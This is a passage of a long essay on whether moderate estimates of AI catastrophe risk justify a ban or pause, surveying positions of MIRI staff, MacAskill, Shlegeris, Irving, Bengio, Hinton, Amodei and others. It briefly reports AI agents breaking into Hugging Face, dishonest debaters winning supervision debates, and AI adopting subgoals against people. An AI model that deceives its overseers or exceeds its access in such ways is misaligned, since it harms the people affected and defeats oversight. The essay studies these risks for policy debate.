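Rob Bensinger of MIRI at first took MacAskill to be telling governments not to intervene. On that reading, a good outcome required that AI assistants could help solve alignment, that there would be enough time, and that even the least careful companies would behave responsibly. Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90 percent confident that all three would hold, which would leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. He wrote that nobody would let their family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. They might if it were the last plane out of a war zone, but they would look desperately for another way out.

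Bensinger's argument against racing thus doesn't rely on MIRI's estimate. By making an exception for the war zone, he also concedes that the comparison works only if there is a safer option.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bensinger that he had misread MacAskill, who considered the situation frightening and the companies reckless. Bensinger replied that, if so, MacAskill seemed to agree with MIRI that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that the world might want one at some point, and that governments should get heavily involved. He said this agreement mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or higher.

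Shlegeris accepted that these weaker claims were the most relevant to deciding what to do. But Yudkowsky and Soares had focused on a much stronger claim, which he and MacAskill thought they had failed to justify, so he considered it reasonable for a reviewer to respond to that one. Bensinger agreed, but wanted reviewers to publicise the shared claims too, especially when writing for a large audience. MacAskill later confirmed that he supported government monitoring of computing power and wanted the option to slow AI down.

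It would be a mistake to read this as agreement on a ban.

The shared claims support having the ability to halt AI development, and perhaps a halt under some future conditions, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop now, possibly for decades. Whether the risk is 20 percent or 95 percent matters for that proposal, because people with lower estimates usually expect more from the alternatives.

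In his own review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris expresses much sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he argues that superintelligence may arrive in a very different world, where powerful AI has existed for some time and researchers have far more experience of AI systems misbehaving. The book's conclusion requires that none of these differences matter. Shlegeris rejects that assumption because he thinks they offer many opportunities to lower the risk, and he finds incremental measures more promising than a ban.

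Shlegeris would endorse a weaker thesis that our survival is uncertain, that society should require developers to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on track to do so. This thesis appears to imply a halt. When a reader told him that the real answer was to pause, he replied that if most people shared his beliefs, the world would handle AI very differently, though he wasn't sure "pause now" described what it would do. His preference for incremental measures therefore seems to depend partly on what he thinks people will agree to.

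Another reader thought the immaturity of alignment research was enough to justify a moratorium, regardless of the book's other arguments. The reader compared relying on AI assistance to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, but after some thought considered the plan only "moderately crazy". One can support a moratorium for this reason without being nearly certain that the plan would fail, as long as a moratorium offers a better chance.

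### Five stages to 2.6 percent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a much lower estimate by multiplying five probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% |
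| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. He still called this risk insane, and compared it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. But he associated a shutdown with people who think doom is almost guaranteed. He thought people who put the chance of doom between 10 and 75 percent should treat AI risk as the leading global priority, but he did not say that this meant a ban. He wanted more alignment research and more government action, and worried that readers of the book would conclude that everything except a ban was futile.

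In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objected to the method because splitting a question into stages and giving each a middling probability can make almost anything look unlikely. Splitting can also make an outcome look likely. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, the chance that AI kills everyone at some point is 63 percent. Harms also thought the five stages left out other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient AI to build weapons. But Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by other AI routes at about 8 percent. If that figure doesn't overlap with his five-stage estimate, his total is nearly 11 percent, which is a moderate estimate.

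His 2.6 percent estimate also assumes a good chance of a halt. In the fourth stage, people respond to a near miss by shutting the AI down and, as Harms paraphrased it with his agreement, banning such systems worldwide until researchers solve alignment. Without that stage, the figure would be 6.5 percent. The first stage also includes the possibility of a global ban. Harms objected to taking reassurance from a figure that is low because it counts on a possible halt.

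Harms replied that Yudkowsky and Soares never argue that readers should be more than 90 percent confident. They argue that everyone would die, which is a claim about the world and not about how sure anyone should be. He thought that a non-expert who finished their one short book as pessimistic as they are would be making a mistake. He also separated the claim in the book's title from the claims that humanity might plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods and that we should take dramatic action to stop until we have better ones.

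If Harms thinks readers should support stopping AI development but should not become nearly certain of doom, then Harms must think the case for stopping does not require near-certainty. That is plausible for some kind of halt.

But the arguments against the joint project and further research still depend on the premise that both would almost certainly fail, so a reader who is only moderately pessimistic needs other reasons to reject them.

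### Would a ban lower the risk?

One participant in the online debate, writing for people with a p(doom) between 10 and 90 percent, doubted that a ban would lower the risk. The participant argued that governments can barely control nuclear weapons and that AI would be much harder. The participant also expected the most dangerous systems to come from new designs that use existing AI models as components, including models that anyone can download, so a ban aimed at enormous data centres might miss them.

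In terms of the formula, this objection is that q is no smaller than p, so it applies at any estimate of the risk. It is a bigger obstacle at moderate estimates, because a failed ban could then raise the risk much more. Suppose the risk is 95 percent, and an attempted ban would change it to 50 percent if it worked and 99 percent if it failed. The attempt lowers the overall risk if its chance of working is more than about 8 percent. If the risk is 20 percent, and the attempt would change it to 10 percent if it worked and 30 percent if it failed, its chance of working has to be more than 50 percent. Someone with a moderate estimate therefore needs much stronger evidence that a ban would work than someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe.

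### Does a precise estimate matter?

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues more generally against debating the exact probability of catastrophe. It says that any probability above 1 percent would make AI the largest existential risk, and that the same safety projects would be worth funding at 1 percent or 99 percent.

A reader who worked on setting priorities strongly disagreed, and would have preferred a reliable figure to billions of dollars for reducing risk. For example, whether a country should race at all depends partly on how the danger of an AI accident compares with the danger of a rival misusing AI. Another reader thought how much the risk could be reduced mattered more than how high it was to begin with.

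The post's author replied that cutting the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent and cutting it from 99 percent to 90 percent would each make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. That is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 1 to 10 percent. The first raises it from 90 to 99 percent, which makes the future 1.1 times as valuable. By the break-even formula, the first cut would justify a halt that lost up to about 9 percent of the future's value, and the second would justify one that lost up to 90 percent.

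The post is therefore more convincing about research grants than about halts. Funding one cheap project rarely prevents funding another, and almost any estimate of the risk will justify both. A halt sacrifices a lot and rules out continuing development, so whether it is worthwhile can depend on the size of the risk. If delay loses very little, as on Bostrom's 2003 view, the difference between a 10 and a 90 percent risk again matters little.

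### A treaty argued from 10 percent

MIRI staff have themselves argued for a halt from moderate estimates of the risk. Soares told Bateman that if a bridge had a 25 percent chance of collapsing, the city would shut it and build a better one. He thought 25 percent was too low an estimate for AI, but still far too high a risk to accept. He also suspected that many researchers with such estimates would welcome a halt but think it impossible.

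The bridge comparison assumes a lot about a halt, because closing a bridge certainly protects the people who would have been on it, and drivers can usually take another route. If a halt would cut a 25 percent risk to zero, it would be worth losing up to 25 percent of the future's value, but only up to about 6 percent if it would cut the risk to 20 percent.

In MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that even this is unacceptable. They cite computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent. They add that other industries take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions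 of times fewer people.

Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the excess in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt might last for decades.

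The treaty would also restrict research, which partly addresses the worry about small projects. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would take 243 times the limit to train today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop research into more efficient methods, although they dislike restricting science. They expect that this could be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

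Their case against the alternatives is more cautious than the book's. They accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They write that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Someone with a moderate estimate of the risk can accept these arguments, which depend on the alternatives being too risky rather than almost certain to fail.

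But the treaty might not be safe enough either. Scher and colleagues say that it is hard to predict how well verification and enforcement would work, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the danger of a secret project and abandoning the agreement. They therefore still need to show that the treaty would leave less risk than a careful programme of research and regulation.

A moderate estimate of the risk also gives weaker support to a halt that lasts decades. Suppose a five-year halt would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, and a 30-year halt would cut it to 2. The extra 25 years would be worthwhile only if the delay lost less than about 3 percent of the remaining value. They easily meet that test on Bostrom's 2003 view, but almost certainly fail it for someone who counts only people alive today, since far more than 3 percent of those people would die in the meantime. Scher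 and colleagues answer that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and that leaders could later decide a shorter one was acceptable.

### What a moderate estimate needs besides

Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent can consistently call for a ban, but has to defend several premises that need less support at 95 percent. The most important is that a ban would leave much less risk than the best alternatives. MacAskill and Shlegeris dispute this premise, and neither Bensinger's plane analogy nor Soares's bridge analogy addresses it. A plausible argument for it is that alignment research is too immature to keep up with AI development, even with help from AI, and that a ban would give researchers time they could use well.

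An advocate of a ban must also justify the losses from delay, by appealing either to the value of the long-term future or to a limit on the risk that some people may impose on others.

An attempt at a ban might also fail. MacAskill counts a ban's unpopularity against it. Bensinger replies that this objection can be self-fulfilling, since many ideas look politically hopeless and then suddenly look feasible. He suggests that people who would support a ban under certain conditions should say so publicly and name the conditions. This takes little effort and could reveal more support than expected, but it does not address the harm that a poorly enforced ban might do.

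Finally, an advocate of an immediate ban has to explain why governments should not prepare one and wait. This part of the case depends least on the estimated probability of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that chips and secret facilities will spread in the meantime. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. All of this could be true whether the probability is 20 percent or 95 percent, although someone who puts it at 20 percent has more to lose by stopping before it is necessary. MIRI itself gives immediate priority to building an "off switch", the monitoring and legal powers needed to stop frontier development, and hopes that this will attract wider support than a full ban.

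## Researchers with moderate estimates who call for a halt

People looking for researchers with moderate estimates who want a halt usually turn to the famous signatories of two open letters, from March 2023 and October 2025. But neither letter contains a probability, and their signatories asked for different things.

### The two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts should write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts should check that developers followed them.

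The open letter's main request was for a voluntary pause, so only the fallback, a government moratorium, counts as a halt. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it did not want to end all AI research or the use of products already on the market, and that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

The letter does not contain the word "extinction." It mentions propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, so someone could have signed mainly out of concern about misinformation.

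The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports going ahead. A short preamble lists potential human extinction after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security.

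| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Who would stop it | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | Not specified |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Signatures | 31,810 | 134,015 |

An earlier count for the statement was 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

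Someone can support the 2025 statement without wanting today's frontier training stopped. Hardin (2026) wrote in the Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the signatories were calling for controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". It also isn't entirely clear what they would prohibit. The preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release requires only that it outperform them on most. Developers could reach the second threshold considerably earlier.

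### Geoffrey Irving: about 50 percent

The clearest case is Geoffrey Irving, who called for a pause in his own article rather than by signing a statement. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on October 3, 2026, he wrote that he saw "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and that the time to pause AI development is now (Irving, 2026).

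His estimate is the chance that everyone dies, so it excludes futures in which people survive under permanent AI control. It has no end date, although he expects what people do in the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. He does not claim precision. He chose even odds because several fundamental debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course.

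Irving's argument differs from that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are confident that alignment will fail with anything like today's methods. Irving thinks it might succeed. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan. They train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise their own training as they improve, and watch closely for bad behaviour. "I think that could work", he said, but he knew of no strong argument that it would.

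His main worry is that all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. He expects models' behaviour to change suddenly once they surpass their human supervisors, and nobody has data from after that point. His example was DeepMind's Sparrow project, in about 2022. The researchers had trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and then taught it to write poetry as well. It still answered questions politely, but it readily wrote racist poems. He accepted that better models may generalise better, but he did not think anyone should rely on that as much as the companies do.

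He also described a more technical problem to 80,000 Hours. One way to supervise a very capable AI is to have it debate another AI in front of a human judge, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. Some debaters won with long, complicated, false arguments in which neither side could find the mistake. A dishonest AI might beat an honest one in the same way, and Irving said researchers still had no good solution.

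He would rather have more time than keep "massively rolling the dice" because a bad enough alignment failure may be irreversible, whereas a developer whose experiment produces a weak model can notice and try again.

Irving wants governments to try three things. Any government can, on its own, build defences against biological and cyber attacks. Governments could also arrange a pause of at least a few months when a company is about to train a very dangerous model, and move resources into safety. Developers could then use safer training methods even if these were two to ten times slower. The most ambitious option is a treaty for a longer slowdown or pause across several countries. He thinks one company would struggle to stop alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough.

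He expects well-aligned superintelligence to solve ageing, among much else, and admits that a pause would make it arrive too late for some people who are now old or ill. But he thinks businesses have barely learned to use the models they already have, and that economic growth would continue for years even if all training stopped. This answers the worry about growth better than the worry about ageing, because people could find new uses for existing models that still can't cure old age.

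Irving's recommendation is easy to defend if the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent. A pause that cut the risk only to 40 percent would be worthwhile even if it sacrificed up to about 17 percent of the value of a good future. Even in Bostrom's 2026 model, it is usually best to wait several years when the initial risk is 50 percent. Irving doesn't estimate the risk after a pause, so he still has to show that a pause would lower it, but he doesn't need to be nearly certain of catastrophe.

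His language changed between the two statements. In June, when Reed asked him about the right time to slow down, he answered "Now" and treated a full pause as one of several options. By October he was calling for a pause. In between, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident may have strengthened his view, or he may use "slow down" and "pause" loosely.

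Irving left government to do alignment research, and he thinks it can help. He is therefore not quite the kind of person MacAskill said he had never met, someone who thinks that only a moratorium would lower the risk.

### Yoshua Bengio: about 20 percent

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI. His institute, Mila, confirms in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he signed the 2023 letter. A few months later, he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 percent. "Catastrophic" is a looser description than Irving's and could include disasters that many people survive.

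He was also among the first to sign the 2025 statement, and his published reasons closely match its two conditions. He says that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and that the public should have a much stronger say. That same month he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If he means this, his support for a prohibition comes from a limit on acceptable risk, like Russell's but possibly much higher, and hardly depends on whether the risk is 20 percent or 5 percent.

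Bengio has since described the danger more urgently, but without a new figure. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He compared the international problem to that of nuclear weapons and asked for treaties, arguing that society needs time to prepare.

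A week later, on September 23, 2026, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said countries should agree that nobody may develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. He also wanted licences for frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance.

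He said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer "no convincing technical solutions". If that is right, and nobody may train a frontier model without first showing that it is safe, then frontier training has to stop for now. He did not use the word "pause" or draw that conclusion in the speech, but it follows from his premises. His proposal amounts to a conditional halt, because a company that found a convincing solution could continue training.

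Bengio is also fairly optimistic, which makes him a good counterexample. He told the Council he was confident that people can create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", which someone nearly certain of catastrophe would be unlikely to say. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build such AI, and Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September. He signed the 2023 letter well before he founded LawZero, which helps answer the possible objection that he would benefit if governments required such AI.

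Bengio compared the situation to driving fast into dense fog with his children and grandson in the car. *Stop AI Now*, by a former master's student of his, uses much the same picture to argue for stopping immediately. It says there may be no cliff in the fog, but if there is one it could be anywhere, and a fast car could not stop in time after the driver saw it. This argument explicitly allows that everything may be fine. It is weaker if the driver has good reason to believe the road is straight for the next mile, which is roughly the position of people who would wait for a warning sign.

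### Geoffrey Hinton: 10 to 20 percent

Hinton shared the Turing Award with Bengio and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His published figures have changed little since then:

- In 2023 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 10 percent. MIRI quotes him giving the same figure as what he would tell governments if he were advising them.
- In 2024 he said that his own view was above 50 percent, but that he gave a lower number because other experts disagreed with him.
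- In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent did not seem an unreasonable estimate, that nobody knew how to make a good one, and that 1 percent would be silly. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported the interview in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).
- In October 2026 he gave the Guardian a range of 10 to 20 percent for extinction in the coming decades, according to a Chinese report on the interview, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*.

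Hinton has changed his estimate of when such a disaster might happen more than his estimate of its probability. He told *Newsnight* that he used to expect it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. A 10 percent risk spread over 10 years is about twice as large per year as the same risk spread over 20, so his alarm has grown to some extent even though his headline figure hasn't changed. The shorter period also leaves less time for a halt to do any good.

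Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in September that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was not making a prediction. He gives a number to show that the danger is serious. Nobody would get into a car, for example, after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. This is a reasonable defence of saying 10 percent in public, but it is also a reason not to put the figure into a formula as though he had calculated it.

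Hinton did not sign the 2023 letter, and in May of that year he told Reuters that a pause in research was unrealistic. In October 2025 he signed the statement on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. His public estimate was much the same on both occasions, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. The later demand was narrower and named no starting date, which may have made it seem more achievable. He had also left Google only days before speaking to Reuters, and had not wanted to criticise the company while he worked there.

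It is less clear whether he wants frontier development to stop now. He briefed US senators on September 16, 2026, and in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reported his warning that AI systems might adopt subgoals that make them "want to get rid of people". On *Newsnight* he again asked for stronger global regulation. He thought countries would eventually cooperate to stop AI from replacing humanity, since none wants that outcome, but wondered whether they would do so in time. His position is therefore better evidence of support for a conditional ban on superintelligence than for an immediate halt.

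### Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Jacob Coxon

Three other researchers often come up as examples, but each lacks something that a clear counterexample needs.

Russell signed both texts, but he has not given a probability of his own, so his signatures are not evidence that someone with a moderate estimate supports a halt. In a comment that Hardin published with the 2025 statement, he called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures in a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing extinction.

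Krueger wants a ban, but his estimate is above the moderate range. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* reports that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. That could mean 55 percent or 85 percent, neither of which is near-certainty. Unless he privately means something like 95 percent, he is evidence that some people call for a ban with estimates that are high but not near-certain.

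Coxon suggested a temporary ban, and Phoenix attributes to him the view that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, which would make him a moderate. But this attribution may be mistaken. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributes the figure to an Anthropic safety researcher and separately quotes a departing employee who accuses the companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon was the departing employee, and the figure probably belongs to his colleague Hubinger. Without an estimate that is definitely Coxon's, we can learn little from his proposal about how people with moderate estimates think.

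| Researcher | Estimate | Event | What he has called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | About 50% (October 2026) | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | A pause now |
| Bengio | About 20% (2023) | A catastrophic outcome | A ban on superintelligence until both conditions hold; proof of safety before training |
| Hinton | 10–20% (October 2026) | Human extinction in the coming decades | A ban on superintelligence until both conditions hold; stronger global regulation |
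| Russell | None | Does not apply | The same conditions, which he does not consider a ban |
| Krueger | "More likely than not" | Human extinction if governments do not change course | An international ban on more powerful AI |
| Coxon | None that is clearly his | Does not apply | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models |

### What does a signature prove?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, argued later in 2023 that hardly anyone really supported the six-month pause. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for a much longer halt, more regulation, or simply more attention to the problem. He also argued that six months was too short to achieve much, since the laboratories might not have started training their next big models by then.

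The refusals to sign support his reading. Yudkowsky, who has one of the highest estimates of the risk, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little and understated the danger, although he considered a six-month moratorium better than none. The commentator thezvi also declined, but announced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed the 2025 statement. Counting signatures on the 2023 letter would therefore miss some of the strongest supporters of a halt and include people who did not want one.

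The 2025 statement is less open to this objection, because a ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety is a substantial demand. But Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, and Russell, one of its most prominent signatories, seem to disagree about whether it is a ban. Tegmark said in the press release that experts "want to ban it". A name on the list doesn't show which of them a signatory agrees with. The employees' statement of July 2026 leaves even more room for interpretation.

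Irving's case is unaffected because he made a proposal in his own words. Bengio's also holds up because his speech to the Security Council is stricter than either text he signed. Hinton's is weaker because it depends much more on his signature.

### Estimates from a different year

A researcher's published estimate may differ from the one they held when they signed a letter. This isn't a problem for Irving, who gave his estimate and his recommendation in the same article. Hinton gave similar figures before and after he signed. Bengio gave his 20 percent estimate only a few months after the first letter but more than two years before the statement, and he could have become much more pessimistic by the time he signed the statement. But his remark about a 1 percent chance, made in the month of the statement, implies that he would have signed even with a far lower estimate.

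Irving writes that our survival depends partly on what people do, so his 50 percent estimate probably allows for some chance of a successful halt. If he thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a halt that removes the danger altogether, his estimate without one is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63 percent, which is high but far from near-certain. For that estimate to exceed 90 percent, he would have to give such a halt at least a 44 percent chance of happening. Nothing he has written suggests that much confidence in governments, and he told Reed that the companies' existing plans could work.

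The same test is even easier to apply to the lower estimates. An overall estimate of 20 percent is compatible with a risk above 90 percent without a halt only if Hinton or Bengio is at least 78 percent confident that governments will intervene successfully. Hinton says he is unsure whether they will act in time, and Bengio complains that companies and countries are taking reckless risks.

### Do researchers say what they think?

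Public estimates may be lower than what researchers privately believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press to sound reasonable, but express fear in private. If this is common, some apparent moderates could secretly be near-certain of catastrophe. Hinton has admitted to a milder adjustment. His own impression in 2024 was above 50 percent, and he lowered it out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. Adjusting for other experts' opinions is a sensible way to form a belief, so the lower figure may still be the one he acts on. But anyone who counts him as a moderate should also mention the higher figure, because by that figure his estimate is high.

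Irving has less reason to understate his estimate. He had already left government, and in the same article he criticised other recent warnings for understating the severity of the situation. People who campaign for a halt may be tempted to exaggerate to persuade readers, and "a coin flip" is memorable. But if Irving exaggerated, his real estimate is lower than 50 percent, which strengthens the counterexample.

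The people in the table are also an unusual group. TIME and the Security Council invite researchers who are famous or have something alarming to say, and the Future of Life Institute collects signatures from people who agree with it. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent and would rather carry on with safety work has less reason to publish both views, and no equally famous letter to sign. Irving is still a counterexample despite this selection, but six well-known names, or even 134,015 signatures, cannot show what share of people with moderate estimates want a halt.

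## Researchers with equal or higher estimates who do not call for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky was almost certain of catastrophe for nearly a year before he publicly called for a halt. In his "death with dignity" post of April 2022, he put humanity's chance of survival at practically zero. He suggested judging work on AI risk by how much it raised the log odds of survival, a scale on which every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent is worth as much on this scale as raising it from 33 percent to 50, so research that would almost certainly fail could still be worth doing.

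In March 2023, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

His estimate was close to 100 percent both times, so the change probably came from his view of what was politically possible. In June 2022 he had written that humanity can't just decide not to build dangerous AI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He argued that if the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would build it a little later, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. By March 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. Friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they said that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He wrote in TIME that this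 gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

By the break-even formula, he should also have favoured a halt in 2022. Even if an attempted halt cut the risk only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, it would double the chance of a good outcome, which would justify losing up to half of the future's value. He would probably have welcomed a halt but saw no point in asking for one. Someone who does not call for a halt may still think that governments ought to impose one.

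### Hendrycks and Kokotajlo

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Published lists of p(doom) figures put his 2023 estimate at more than 80 percent. In May 2023 his centre organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without specifying how to reduce it.

In March 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They rejected a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. They proposed that states instead deter each other from rushing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary.

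A person who puts the risk at 80 percent can coherently prefer deterrence to a treaty, for instance if they think a treaty would leave the risk unchanged and deterrence would lower it to 60 percent. Deterrence is also a form of restraint, because it would stop the most reckless projects if it worked. But the deterrence proposal is nearly two years old, so it is better evidence that a high risk estimate has been combined with a preference for deterrence than of what Hendrycks wants today.

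Daniel Kokotajlo used to be a similar case. Soon after leaving OpenAI in 2024, he told the New York Times that there was a 70 percent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The open letter he helped organise at the time asked companies to let employees warn the public about risks without retaliation, but it did not ask for a halt.

He now directs the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, a plan to slow AI development rather than halt it. The legal site Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, the roadmap that contains the plan, as recommendations for delaying superintelligence. He discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

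On December 1, however, Lifland wrote for the organisation that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Kokotajlo runs the organisation, so unless he disagrees with it, he now supports a halt. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

### Hubinger and Nanda

In a reply to Coxon reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He did not recommend any policy in the reply.

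In 2023 he had defended responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to stop training if its models become dangerously capable before its safeguards are ready. He considered this a better way to get a pause than demanding one outright, because such a policy sets conditions for both stopping and resuming training. A conditional pause of this kind depends on companies keeping their promises.

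Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind. In a video for the non-profit Palisade Research, he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, quotes him on the danger but not on how to respond to it. His choice to work on safety research does not mean he opposes a halt.

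Both men gave a minimum, so either could have an estimate well above 10 percent.

### What Amodei wants instead

In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that advanced AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so.

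His 25 percent estimate therefore matters less to his position than his belief that people can make the risk "very small" with the right choices. Suppose careful development would lower the risk from 25 percent to 3 percent, and an attempted halt would lower it to 2 percent. The halt would then justify a loss from delay of only about 1 percent. If the halt instead let an authoritarian state take the lead and left the risk above 3 percent, it would not justify any loss.

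Amodei does want a slowdown. His outline for legislation would make companies assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access. As Lifland quotes the outline, the government could also block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Using this power against every frontier company would amount to a halt. So Amodei objects to stopping now, but he is willing to give the government the power to stop companies later.

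His proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's group modelled how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
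| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues gains only two or three days. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Amodei had argued in his September essay that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures his waiting period would gain less than half a year. He could answer that his outline lets a regulator make the period much longer.

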